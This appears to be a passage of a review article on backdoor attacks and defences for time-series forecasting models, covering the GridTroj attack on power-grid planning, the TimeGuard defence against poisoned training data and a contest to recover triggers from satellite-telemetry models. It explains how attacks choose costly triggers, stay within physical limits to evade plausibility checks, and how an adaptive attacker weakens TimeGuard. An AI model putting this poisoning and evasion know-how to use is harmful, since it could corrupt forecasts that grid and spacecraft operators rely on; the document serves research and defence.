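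### From a false forecast to a bad decision

A forecast can be wrong without affecting any decision. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in simulated electricity distribution networks. A model predicts the next day's resources, such as solar output, and software uses the forecast to plan how to run the network. The researchers then apply the plan to the actual conditions and compare the result with that of the best plan possible under a perfect forecast.

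To choose its pattern, their attack, GridTroj, first finds the part of the day when a forecasting error would be most costly. It then looks for real past readings that would cause an especially bad plan at that time and adjusts them within physical limits. The table shows how much worse the results were than with a perfect forecast, averaged over four test networks with 13 to 123 connection points.

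| Planning task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling voltage | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| Scheduling power purchases and storage | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Both, plus electric-car charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

GridTroj did 1.3 to 2 times as much harm as BackTime for the same amount of distortion in the forecast. Pattern error is therefore a poor guide to the harm a backdoor can cause. Voltages outside the permitted range remained rare in the voltage task, though their share rose from 0.12% to 0.80%.

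In a worked example on the 33-point network, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power. The transformer and capacitor settings, which control voltage, stayed the same, but the batteries stored too little energy in advance. As a result, the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging in the evening. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator could not reduce charging, the planning software found no workable solution.

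These results come from simulations that carry out each plan as written. An operator who updated the forecast during the day could correct some of the errors before evening, but the study did not test this.

The study also found that a simple check for physically impossible data can catch cruder attacks. BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced such data, including solar output at night and wind power that did not match the wind speed. GridTroj produced almost none, because its design includes physical limits.

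### Why other defences fail on forecasts

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and found that most of them hardly worked. They give two reasons. First, many defences judge a whole window at once, but the attacker usually changes only some of its channels, so the clean channels dilute the evidence. Second, other defences look for training examples with unusual losses, but in forecasting the losses on poisoned windows became similar to those on clean ones within a few passes through the data.

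STRIP, the defence that screens live inputs by mixing them together, took 278 seconds to check 200 windows of traffic data, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasts alone, and did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning helped somewhat but required data that the owner knew was clean.

### How TimeGuard works

TimeGuard is for an owner who trains a forecaster on a record that might be poisoned. It needs no trusted data.

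1. It treats each channel of each window as a separate example, so it can discard one suspicious channel and keep the others.
2. It briefly trains a second model to predict the past from the future. The attacker planted a rule that leads from trigger to pattern, which may not work in reverse, so TimeGuard prefers examples that the backward model predicts well.
3. It measures how closely each example resembles its nearest neighbours, with most weight on the readings around the start of the forecast. Poisoned examples tend to form a tight cluster, because they share a similar trigger and pattern. TimeGuard prefers examples that stand apart.
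4. It starts training the forecaster only on examples that pass both tests.
5. It then adds more examples in stages. At each stage, it finds those least similar to the examples still excluded and admits the ones with the lowest loss, until it is using half of the data.

The score in step 3 is

S(x) = average of (1 − r(x, x′)) over the K nearest neighbours x′

where r is the weighted correlation between two examples. A low score means that near-copies exist elsewhere in the record.

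The table shows averages over three forecasters. FreqBack is the attack based on sensitive frequencies, adapted here from classification to forecasting. A good defence keeps clean error low and raises pattern error.

| Dataset and attack | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, TimeGuard | Pattern error, no defence | Pattern error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, fixed random trigger | 17.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 104.7 |
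| PEMS03, FreqBack | 17.6 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 57.8 |
| PEMS03, BackTime | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 39.3 |
| Weather, BackTime | 10.8 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 66.5 |
| ETTm1, BackTime | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

The defence was weakest on ETTm1, which has only seven channels. Clean error rose by about 14% on that dataset, exceeding the paper's claimed limit of 5%, although the limit held for the traffic data.

Nguyen and colleagues combine the two errors into one score:

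score = ½ · (1 + gain − cost)

gain = 1 − (pattern error before / pattern error after)

cost = 1 − (clean error before / clean error after)

Negative gains and costs count as zero, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. For BackTime on PEMS03, the gain is 0.64 and the cost is 0.02, which gives a score of 0.81.

The score is flawed because it improves whenever a forecast moves away from the attacker's curve, even if the forecast gets no closer to the truth. The pattern error of 104.7 is about three times the distance that Lin and colleagues measured for normal models on the same traffic data without a trigger. The defended model might therefore still give bad forecasts when the trigger is present, though not the ones the attacker wanted. Comparing its triggered forecasts with the actual traffic would show whether it does.

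When the researchers judged whole windows instead of separate channels, TimeGuard worked no better than no defence. Without the similarity check in step 5, its score against BackTime fell from 0.81 to 0.59. Removing the backward model hardly changed the score.

TimeGuard was also tested against an attacker who knew about it, made the poisoned data easier to predict backwards and spread out the tight cluster. This weakened the defence but did not defeat it. With TimeGuard, pattern error was 30.6 for the new attack, compared with 39.3 for ordinary BackTime. Without a defence, pattern error for the new attack was 15.3.

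TimeGuard made training take 1.58 times as long but adds no delay once the model is in use. It cannot protect a customer who outsources training, as BadTime's victims do, or downloads a finished model.

### Recovering triggers from satellite models

An owner who has only the finished model could try to work out the trigger from it. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, 2025) describes a contest on this problem, part of a project funded by the European Space Agency. The organizers poisoned 45 models that forecast satellite telemetry, the stream of measurements a spacecraft sends to its operators, and asked contestants to reconstruct the trigger in each. They had in mind an attacker who poisons new data while operators keep fine-tuning a model already in service. More than 200 teams took part, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*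 (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026).

The organizers supplied Neural Cleanse as a starting point but warned that it was not designed for time series. Tests by Nguyen and colleagues suggest one difficulty, which is that a method that searches for a trigger across all channels at once can produce one that spreads into channels the attacker never touched.
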